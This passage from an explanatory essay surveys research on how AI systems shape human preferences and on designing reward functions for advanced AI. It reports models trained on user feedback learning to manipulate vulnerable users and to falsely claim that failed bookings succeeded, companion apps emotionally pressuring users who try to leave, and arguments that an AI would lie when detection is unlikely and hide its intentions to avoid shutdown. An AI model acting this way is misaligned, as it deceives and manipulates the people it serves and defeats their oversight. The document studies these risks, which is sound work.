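| By his current wants, planning only one day ahead | Nothing | Overlooks delayed harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Every day by one set of wants that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Someone has to make that choice |
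| By every set of wants he could have, none of which may rate the plan below doing nothing | Nothing | Often leaves no option except doing nothing |

Under simplifying assumptions, existing systems roughly match some of the rows. A recommender system that maximizes clicks over time scores each day by what the user wants that day. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles scoring by final wants, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to flatter or persuade them.

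An AI that scores outcomes by Bob's initial wants can't change the standard by changing what he wants. But if it had first met Bob as a believer, it would have kept him one, and pulled him back if he drifted away. Serving initial wants can even require changing them. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted above all to be a poet, even if it didn't make him happy. An assistant that scores outcomes by this ambition will encourage him to become a poet, and will keep encouraging him after he comes to hate the life.

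Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, which means they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the designers know everything a person could want and how each action would change what the person wants. Real designers don't know this, which makes the problem harder. It also isn't always clear what "doing nothing" means, since a news feed has to show something.

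We can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. The scores could be the same if the AI had steered Bob to piano practice instead of conspiracy content, and he hated practicing at first but loved it once he could play. Many people would be glad that the AI had got him through the first few weeks.

### How far ahead the AI plans

Bob's AI gains from making him a believer only if it plans at least three days ahead, because the second day only makes up for the loss on the first. A theorem in Carroll and colleagues' paper generalizes this. In it, a person has two possible sets of wants, and the AI can take an action that permanently replaces the old set with the new one. The AI scores each day by the wants the person has that day. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change,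 even if the change brings a loss of 100 at first and a gain of only 1 a day afterward.

Shorter plans have a different problem. A misleading headline may get a click today but lose the reader's trust next month. A system that plans one step ahead will choose that headline every time, while one that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid such clickbait. So designers can't remove the incentive to influence people just by choosing the right planning length.

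### Finding the users who can be swayed

Choices and stated approval are probably the easiest targets to influence, since an AI only has to get a click or a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users talked about their problems as they might to a therapist, and some approved of replies that encouraged them to do something harmful. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

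A developer who looked at average behaviour would probably miss this. In the 2% case, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training didn't help much, and filtering the training data with a second model helped only in some settings.

In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered out such lies, it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Training favoured this because the model couldn't book the tickets but could make users want them less.

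These experiments show what training can produce, but not how real people would respond, because Williams and colleagues used only simulated users. They accept that the simulated feedback isn't representative in every setting. The simulated users in the therapy-like conversations already wanted to do something harmful, so the model exploited a desire rather than creating one. The main model was small, though a larger one developed similar behaviour.

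### Triggering innate rewards

An innate reward function may be harder to change. Weeks of videos could change how the commuter likes to spend her evenings, but they probably wouldn't change her innate responses to sugar or pain. This follows from Butlin's definition, not from an experiment.

An AI may not need to change a person's reward function if it can easily trigger the existing one with a substitute, such as a chatbot in place of a friend. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that companion chatbots, which companies build for lasting emotional relationships, engage two behavioural systems. The attachment system, which he describes as innate, leads people in distress to seek comfort from someone reliable. The caregiving system leads people to comfort others who seem distressed.

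De Freitas expects chatbots to trigger these systems unusually strongly because they are always available, seem to understand and don't appear to judge. In one study, users of the companion app Replika said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

He also describes an audit of five major companion apps, all of which put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave. One message read "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. A person who stays to comfort a chatbot responds as she would to a friend, but De Freitas regards the chatbot's distress as simulated.

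De Freitas doesn't discuss reward functions, but Butlin counts some social interactions among innate rewards. It is therefore reasonable to infer that an AI serving a person's reward function could exploit those interactions in this way, without using an electrode or changing her innate dispositions.

The comfort can be real, too. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Over a week of daily use, the relief recurred but didn't build up. In another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had briefly met beforehand.

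### A month with a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people come to "want" such an AI while "liking" it less. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and one topic, either personal and emotional matters or UK politics. Participants talked with the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

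The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

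In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth session, the lead was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder versions more. But sadness when conversations ended, which the researchers used to measure "wanting", rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones.

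Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's feelings changed over time. About 45% came to like the AI more and feel sadder at parting, while 23% came to feel sadder but like it less. The second pattern was more common with relationship-seeking versions of the AI. For every 23 people who used one instead of a relationship-avoiding version, about one more person would show this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional matters, it was one more for every 11.

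The evidence that "liking" faded is good, but the evidence about "wanting" is weaker. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. Sadness at a goodbye also differs from the cue-triggered pull that Berridge and Robinson describe. The schedule fixed how often people talked to the AI, so they couldn't show a growing urge by using it more. At the end they could spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did, but the relationship-seeking versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the others.

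After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional health or on their loneliness and social connection. The estimates were precise enough to make a large average effect unlikely. But we can't conclude much from the trial about people who spend hours a day with a companion app or who were already in crisis.

Kirk and colleagues note that companies typically train models on ratings of single interactions, when a friendly manner is most appealing. People liked moderately friendly versions best, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of friendliness. Using these versions increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, so a company that trains on its users' current wants may be training on wants that its earlier models helped create.

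Later work adds some evidence about longer use. *Living with AI Companions* finds that "sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction". This doesn't establish the cause, since people who are becoming isolated may turn to chatbots. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that some participants became dependent on a companion after telling it their problems and receiving support. One of them was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". She may have become dependent because she was lonely, as much as the other way around.

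### Who guides the reflection?

Considered values don't depend on what a person happens to want now, so they may seem safer from an AI's influence, but that depends on how the AI's designers measure them. If the target is what the smoker would conclude without the AI's influence, changing her mind won't improve the AI's score. But nobody could then confirm the AI's prediction, as with Yudkowsky's proposal.

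If the AI instead helps her reflect and then asks what she thinks, she can correct it, but it can also influence her answer. It could decide which facts she hears first, how vividly to describe them and when she has thought long enough. Kanwal and Tran conclude in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that asking people what they want is itself an intervention. If Byrnes is right that people's desires don't converge on anything in particular, an AI that guided the smoker's reflection might be able to choose which of several conclusions she reached, and she would sincerely endorse any of them.

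### Which changes are legitimate?

An AI that never changed what anyone wanted would be a poor teacher. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately try to develop fairness and tolerance, and that public health programmes consider it legitimate to try to change people's desire to smoke. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI should not change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes.

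The new desire alone doesn't show whether the change was legitimate. The commuter might come to love opera because she kept going with a friend and learned to follow it, or because a feed showed her little else for months. One possible test is whether she chose the process and could have stopped it. She could have stopped going with her friend or closed the feed, but she may not have noticed that the feed was changing her taste.

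Another test is whether the person wanted to change in this way. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls such wishes preference-change preferences. The smoker has one if she wants to stop craving cigarettes. The paper argues that people have good reason to accept influences that are not manipulative, are meant to serve their best interests and help them reach their goals. It adds that a weak wish to change shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary desire. The test is less helpful for experiences that a person can't yet judge, such as college for the woman whose town has none.

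Approval afterwards is weak evidence that the influence was good if the influence itself can produce the approval, as it does in Bob's case. The last objective in the table of eight deals with this by requiring approval from every point of view. Suppose an assistant could enrol the commuter in an evening class. It may do so if the class is worth +1 by her present wants and +20 by the wants she would have afterwards. If she slightly dreads the class, so that it is worth −1 by her present wants, the assistant may not enrol her, however much she would have loved it, though a good friend might at least urge her to try one lesson.

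Kanwal and Tran want AI to influence people's values only in ways that keep those values coherent, endorsed on reflection, well grounded in knowledge and protected from manipulation, and that leave people empowered when the future is uncertain. The knowledge condition would rule out Bob's conversion if the conspiracy theories are false. It helps less with opera, because someone can know the same facts before and after she learns to love it.

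Designers also have to work out why a person's answers have changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgements shift when researchers ask them again. If they are gradually forming a settled view, a system should give more weight to their later answers. If their answers vary at random, it should use methods that tolerate noise. People who talk to an AI every day may also be learning to agree with it.

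The smoker's assistant could help her lose her desire for cigarettes by giving her accurate information and booking a clinic appointment that she can cancel. It could also quietly fill her feed with frightening stories. She might be equally glad a year later, but only the first approach lets her see what the assistant is doing and stop it. The case is harder if the smoker has never said she wants to quit. A rule that she must approve of every influence at the time could forbid the assistant from even mentioning the clinic if the suggestion annoyed her.

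## Should an AI have a human-like reward function of its own?

An assistant built to promote the smoker's wants needs rules against manipulating her, whereas a good friend wouldn't want to manipulate her. Designers could therefore try to build an AI that cares about people roughly as people care about one another, by giving it something like the innate rewards behind human kindness and letting it form its own desires.

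### Controlled AI and social-instinct AI

Steven Byrnes works on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that doesn't exist yet but could invent technologies and run complex projects, using learning algorithms similar to the brain's. He sees two broad ways to make it safe. For "controlled AGI", designers decide what the system should try to do and build it to do that. Value learning belongs here, whichever alignment target they choose. For "social-instinct AGI", designers work out which innate drives lead people to behave well, edit out the unpleasant ones and install the rest. They don't choose the system's goals, but they trust it because they understand where those goals came from.

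Byrnes recommends research on both human-like rewards and control, partly because designers could combine them, but he is much more pessimistic about control. People show that innate rewards can produce kindness, while nature offers no example of a controlled AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) adds that a sufficiently human-like AGI can probably bring about a good future if people can, and that if people can't, humanity is doomed whatever it builds. This argument depends heavily on the AGI being sufficiently human-like, and an AGI would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed.

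A loving upbringing would not be enough for an AI without human-like drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in affectionate families, and some have mauled people as adults.

### Sympathy and approval

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) places people's innate social drives in the steering system, the largely inborn part of the brain in Byrnes's theory. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he describes a single circuit there that he thinks produces four kinds of reward. The kind a person gets depends on whether she regards the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about her.

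| | The other person is not thinking about her | The other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: she wants the friend to be happy | Approval reward: she wants the friend to think well of her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: she wants the enemy to suffer | Provocation reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward works in steps. Say the commuter hears that her friend Anna has recovered from an illness:

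1. She thinks about Anna, and her brain registers that she is thinking about a person.
2. She has a sense of how Anna feels, which is relieved.
3. Because she regards Anna as a friend, Anna's relief gives her a positive reward. The more important Anna seems to her, the larger the reward.
4. Learning attaches value to whatever she was thinking just before the reward. Anna's good health comes to seem good in itself, so the next time Anna is ill she wants to help.

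If she brings Anna soup and Anna is grateful, she also gets approval reward. *Social drives 2* (2025) traces several familiar motives to approval reward, including the desire to help, the desire for credit and the habit of following the norms of people one admires. Pride is a milder reward that comes from imagined approval, and Byrnes thinks some people seek it thousands of times a day.

He thinks approval also affects which desires people regard as their own. A woman whose friends admire long walks may see an evening reading in bed as a lapse, but if her friends were great readers, she might see the walk that way instead. If he is right, even her considered values come partly from an innate reward.

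Sympathy reward and approval reward restrain each other. An AI with only sympathy reward would want people to feel pleasure whether or not they agreed to it, and might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. People seldom want to do this, and Byrnes thinks that's because approval reward leads them to take pride in respecting other people's wishes.

He would leave out the two hostile rewards by permanently setting the circuit to "friend". An AI could still stop a bully out of sympathy for the victim. But he worries that removing a major human emotion might interfere with how the circuit simulates other people's feelings.

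The theory is speculative. Nobody has identified the groups of neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. One reader objected that approval can explain why people follow norms, but not why they first began to punish others for harmless offences such as unfashionable clothes. Byrnes replied that anger starts in ordinary conflicts, as when two sisters want different dinners, and then becomes a recognized sign of what a person values, though he admitted he hadn't worked out every step.

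### Why the reward must depend on thoughts

Most reward functions in AI research depend only on an agent's behaviour and its effects on the world. Byrnes calls these "behaviourist" and argues in *Reward Function Design* that they will eventually teach a capable AI to deceive people, because they can penalise only the lies that somebody detects.

Suppose an AI gets a reward of 5 for a lie that works and −20 for one that its trainers detect. If they detect a fraction *p* of its lies, the average reward for lying is

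5(1 − p) − 20p = 5 − 25p

This is positive whenever *p* is below 0.2. An AI that can judge its chances of being caught will learn to lie only when they are low. Better detection leaves fewer opportunities to lie undetected, but it also trains the AI to recognize them.

Human rewards can depend on what a person believes. Byrnes imagines a powerful being who offers him a small benefit, such as a bubble tea for his wife, if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would find out. He would refuse because, if he pressed the button, he would believe the aliens had died, and sympathy reward responds to that belief.

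Byrnes uses the example of a large spider to explain how a brain could do this. An innate circuit can detect a spider in view, but it cannot directly detect one that a person only knows is behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, closing her eyes would make her feel better, and she would soon learn to do so. In his account, the brain learns to predict the innate reaction from her thoughts, and the prediction itself triggers a negative reward, so the spider is still unpleasant when she can't see it.

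A human-like reward function for an AI would need to read the AI's thoughts. Byrnes suggests letting the AI watch videos of people until it forms concepts of their emotions, then having programmers find and label those concepts in the AI. The reward function could then respond whenever the AI believed that someone was happy. He calls this a tentative preference. No one yet has a complete enough model of human emotions to write the labels.

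### What a trained agent wants

Even a well-designed reward function would not determine what the AI wanted. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which need not involve thinking about reward. If a trainer presses a button each time an AI puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that recognize rubbish and pick it up. If the AI later learns what the button does, it will already want to tidy up. It can foresee that pressing the button would make it want to press buttons, so it leaves the button alone.

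Turner disputes the assumption that, because training selects agents that get a lot of reward, it must produce agents that want reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching the one red object in a room, training favours a liking for red objects as much as a liking for reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people want many other things.

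Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that collects the most reward, but they assume, in effect, that it explores everything. Turner points out that such a learner would cross the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. Real agents don't explore everything. Many people, for example, never try cocaine.

In 2023, Turner added a note that limits the argument to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the world. Byrnes's hypothetical AGI would plan with such a model, so the argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to it. Turner also accepts that people care somewhat about reward. He thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza and feel no pleasure.

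The opposing view is that reward is a success metric. Agents usually pursue things like pizza or a tidy room, but they use reward to judge and revise these aims. When the commuter decides whether to try a new café instead of her usual one, for example, she needs a common measure of value to weigh the coffee she knows against the chance of finding something better. An AI that stopped learning after training could keep the aims it had then, but one that kept learning, as people do, would keep revising its aims by its measure of success.

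On either view, an AI with copied human rewards would not simply try to maximize them. But if the success-metric view is right, any mistake in the reward function would keep affecting an AI that was still learning, long after its designers had judged it kind.

### Too close a fit, or too loose

Designers therefore have to decide how closely an AI's desires should match its reward function. Byrnes thinks both extremes are dangerous. An AI might, for example, get a reward when a detector inside it registers the belief that someone is happy.

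- If the designers keep adjusting its desires to this reward, the AI will eventually find a case where the detector is wrong, or where "happy" doesn't mean what they intended. It might discover a drug that keeps people smiling, for example, and come to want everyone to take it.
- If they stop adjusting its desires once it seems kind, those desires will depend on the concepts it had at the time. Later it may learn that a computer can run a copy of a person, or change its mind about what a person is. Nobody can predict what its old desire to make people happy would then lead it to do. The result would also depend on the order of its experiences.

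Most people would approve of the loose fit in the case of the woman who refuses the addictive drug, but an AI's programmer could not count on a loose fit to produce good desires.

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes leans towards continuing to adjust the desires, because this is already how people live. He hopes a far-sighted AI would take care to preserve the values most important to it. He had earlier associated a loose fit with kindness, but now thinks a loose fit on its own produces things like phobias and excessive caution. Kindness comes instead from a reward that depends on the right thing, such as the belief that someone else is happy.

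### Kind and cruel people

Similar basic rewards can lead to very different behavior in people. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people have innate social drives that make them care about others and about norms. Yet some of them grow up kind and others cruel, and the same man may be gentle with his children and brutal to prisoners.

Sympathy reward helps explain the brutality. Because another person's suffering is unpleasant, people have a reason to relieve it, but they can also escape the feeling by looking away or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, isn't important or is really doing fine. Approval reward depends on whom a person admires. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds much more readily than they copy forty-year-olds, and a boy whose idols are ruthless may take pride in being ruthless.

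People's innate rewards differ, however. Byrnes thinks many differences in personality come from innate drives of different strengths, mainly because studies of heredity suggest that genes play a large role. Some cruel people may therefore have unusual reward functions. But genes don't explain everything, since identical twins also differ and moral views about slavery have varied greatly between cultures. To predict what an AI would become, designers would need to understand how the strengths of its drives interact with its experience. Byrnes plans to look for clues in research on personality.

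Byrnes doubts one method, choosing someone (call him Hugh) for the AI to admire. If the AI wants Hugh's approval, it will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because Hugh reacts to how honest it seems. Byrnes would prefer honesty to come from an innate dislike of confusion. An AI that enjoyed understanding things might admire others who enjoyed it too, and then take pride in finding and sharing the truth.

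His favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which he acknowledges resembles him, and ask it how to protect the world from dangerous AI. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but he thinks his other ideas are worse.

### Would kindness survive great power?

Human kindness developed among people of similar power, but an AGI might be far more powerful than anyone. Byrnes examines this problem through an imaginary debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

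The pessimist points out that Byrnes often avoids lying because he imagines getting caught. An AGI clever enough to be certain of escaping detection wouldn't imagine this, so it wouldn't be restrained in the same way. The optimist replies that Byrnes is embarrassed to get caught lying even when the other person wouldn't mind. He is also happy to disagree in public with people who will think less of him for it, so he seems to care more about being honest than about his reputation. And people can take pride in how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though they can't manipulate either one.

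Byrnes concludes that some forms of pride could survive a great imbalance of power, but only in the right kind of system. The evidence is thin because it comes mostly from the introspection of one man who has never been able to act without consequences.

He also worries about which beings the AI would count as people. It might sympathize with too few and treat humans as humans treat bacteria, or sympathize with too many and spend its resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

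A third worry is that if an AI wanted people to feel pleasure and also wanted to follow their norms, it might gradually shift those norms until everyone accepted a life of drugged bliss. The optimist expects the AI to notice this and object, unless its sympathy is strong enough to overwhelm everything else, but nobody knows how strong that would be.

### Rewards from measurements

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a reward function that doesn't imitate innate drives. They expect future AI to learn mainly from its own experience, with rewards that come from measurable quantities such as heart rate, exam results, profit, pleasure and pain. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. If a user asked to get fitter, it might use her heart rate, sleep and daily steps.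 Byrnes quotes the essay at length in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

Her satisfaction would then adjust the network, so the system would learn on two levels. The AI would pursue the measured signals at the lower level, while her feedback would correct the choice of signals at the upper level. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a lot of learning.

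For the smoker, the reward might depend on the carbon monoxide in her breath and on how satisfied she says she is. Byrnes objects that an AI can earn this sort of reward without doing what the user wanted. It could strap a step counter to a machine that shakes paint tins, or have someone else blow into the smoker's breath monitor. A more powerful AI could force her to exercise, or to report that she was satisfied.

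Silver has suggested that human distress would act as a warning. If an AI started covering the world with paperclips, people would become upset, and the system would change its mix of signals. Byrnes replies that the AI could get the same reward by altering people so they showed less distress. He thinks every available mix would be dangerous in a sufficiently capable AI, so a better way of choosing among them wouldn't help. Programmers can correct such faults now by switching the system off and editing it, but an AI good enough at planning would anticipate this and hide its intentions.

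This criticism is strongest if the AI's desires closely match its reward. On Turner's view, the AI might instead come to like helping smokers quit, but Silver and Sutton's plan includes nothing to make that likely. Byrnes argues that an agent without social drives can learn what people want without caring whether they get it.

Shorter-term rewards would reduce the danger but would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes has no complete alternative and admits that a safe reward function may not exist.

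### Serving her or caring about her

An AI that models the smoker's reward function in order to serve her has different weaknesses from an AI with human-like rewards of its own.

| | AI that serves her reward function | AI with human-like rewards of its own |
|---|---|---|
| What designers must discover | Her particular reward function, if she has only one | Which innate drives produce kindness, and how |
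| What the AI wants for itself | Nothing, if the design works | At least approval, and more if designers copy more |
| Harmful human rewards | Part of the target, unless designers exclude them | Designers can leave them out of the AI |
| A likely failure | Giving her electrodes or substitutes | Making people blissful or adoring |
| What designers know about its aims | The target they chose | Mainly the drives its aims grew from |

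An AI with a complete copy of a human reward function, unlike one that only models a person's rewards, would want things for itself. It might want status, company and an equivalent of food, such as a reliable supply of electricity, and it could compete with people for all of these.

Byrnes would copy far less than the whole function, but he can't leave out the desire for approval, which the AI would want for itself. An assistant that wanted the smoker to like it might avoid mentioning the clinic. A much more powerful one might alter her brain to make her adore it. He hopes pride in honesty would prevent this.

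However, a social-instinct AI could have its own reasons to respect her. It might refuse to fake a friendship because it didn't want to be a fraud, even if the fake would perfectly satisfy her reward function. It would still have to find out what she wanted, since a sympathetic friend who doesn't know can end up giving her what the friend would like. If its idea of kindness turned out to be wrong, the designers would have to change its drives or upbringing and start again, because they couldn't correct it by choosing a different target.

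### How far this applies to language models

Most of these arguments concern agents that learn their behaviour mainly from reward. Language models learn much of their behaviour by predicting text, which trains them directly to write what a person would write next. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would imitate people only if they found it rewarding. Byrnes therefore treats a chatbot's apparent kindness as some evidence, with caveats, that it isn't hiding complete indifference. Turner says that starting from a trained language model changes which computations reward can strengthen, but that he hasn't analysed how.

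The argument about detected lies applies more directly. When raters or a reward model score a finished answer, a false answer that looks true earns the same score as a true one. The scores also work somewhat like approval without any of the other social drives, and an update to GPT-4o showed that a model can learn to flatter users when approval counts for too much.

In 2025, Byrnes thought language models still got most of their abilities from predicting text, but he already saw a small but growing amount of callous behaviour in models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. He expects his argument about deception to apply fully to any future language model that gets its abilities mainly from reward.
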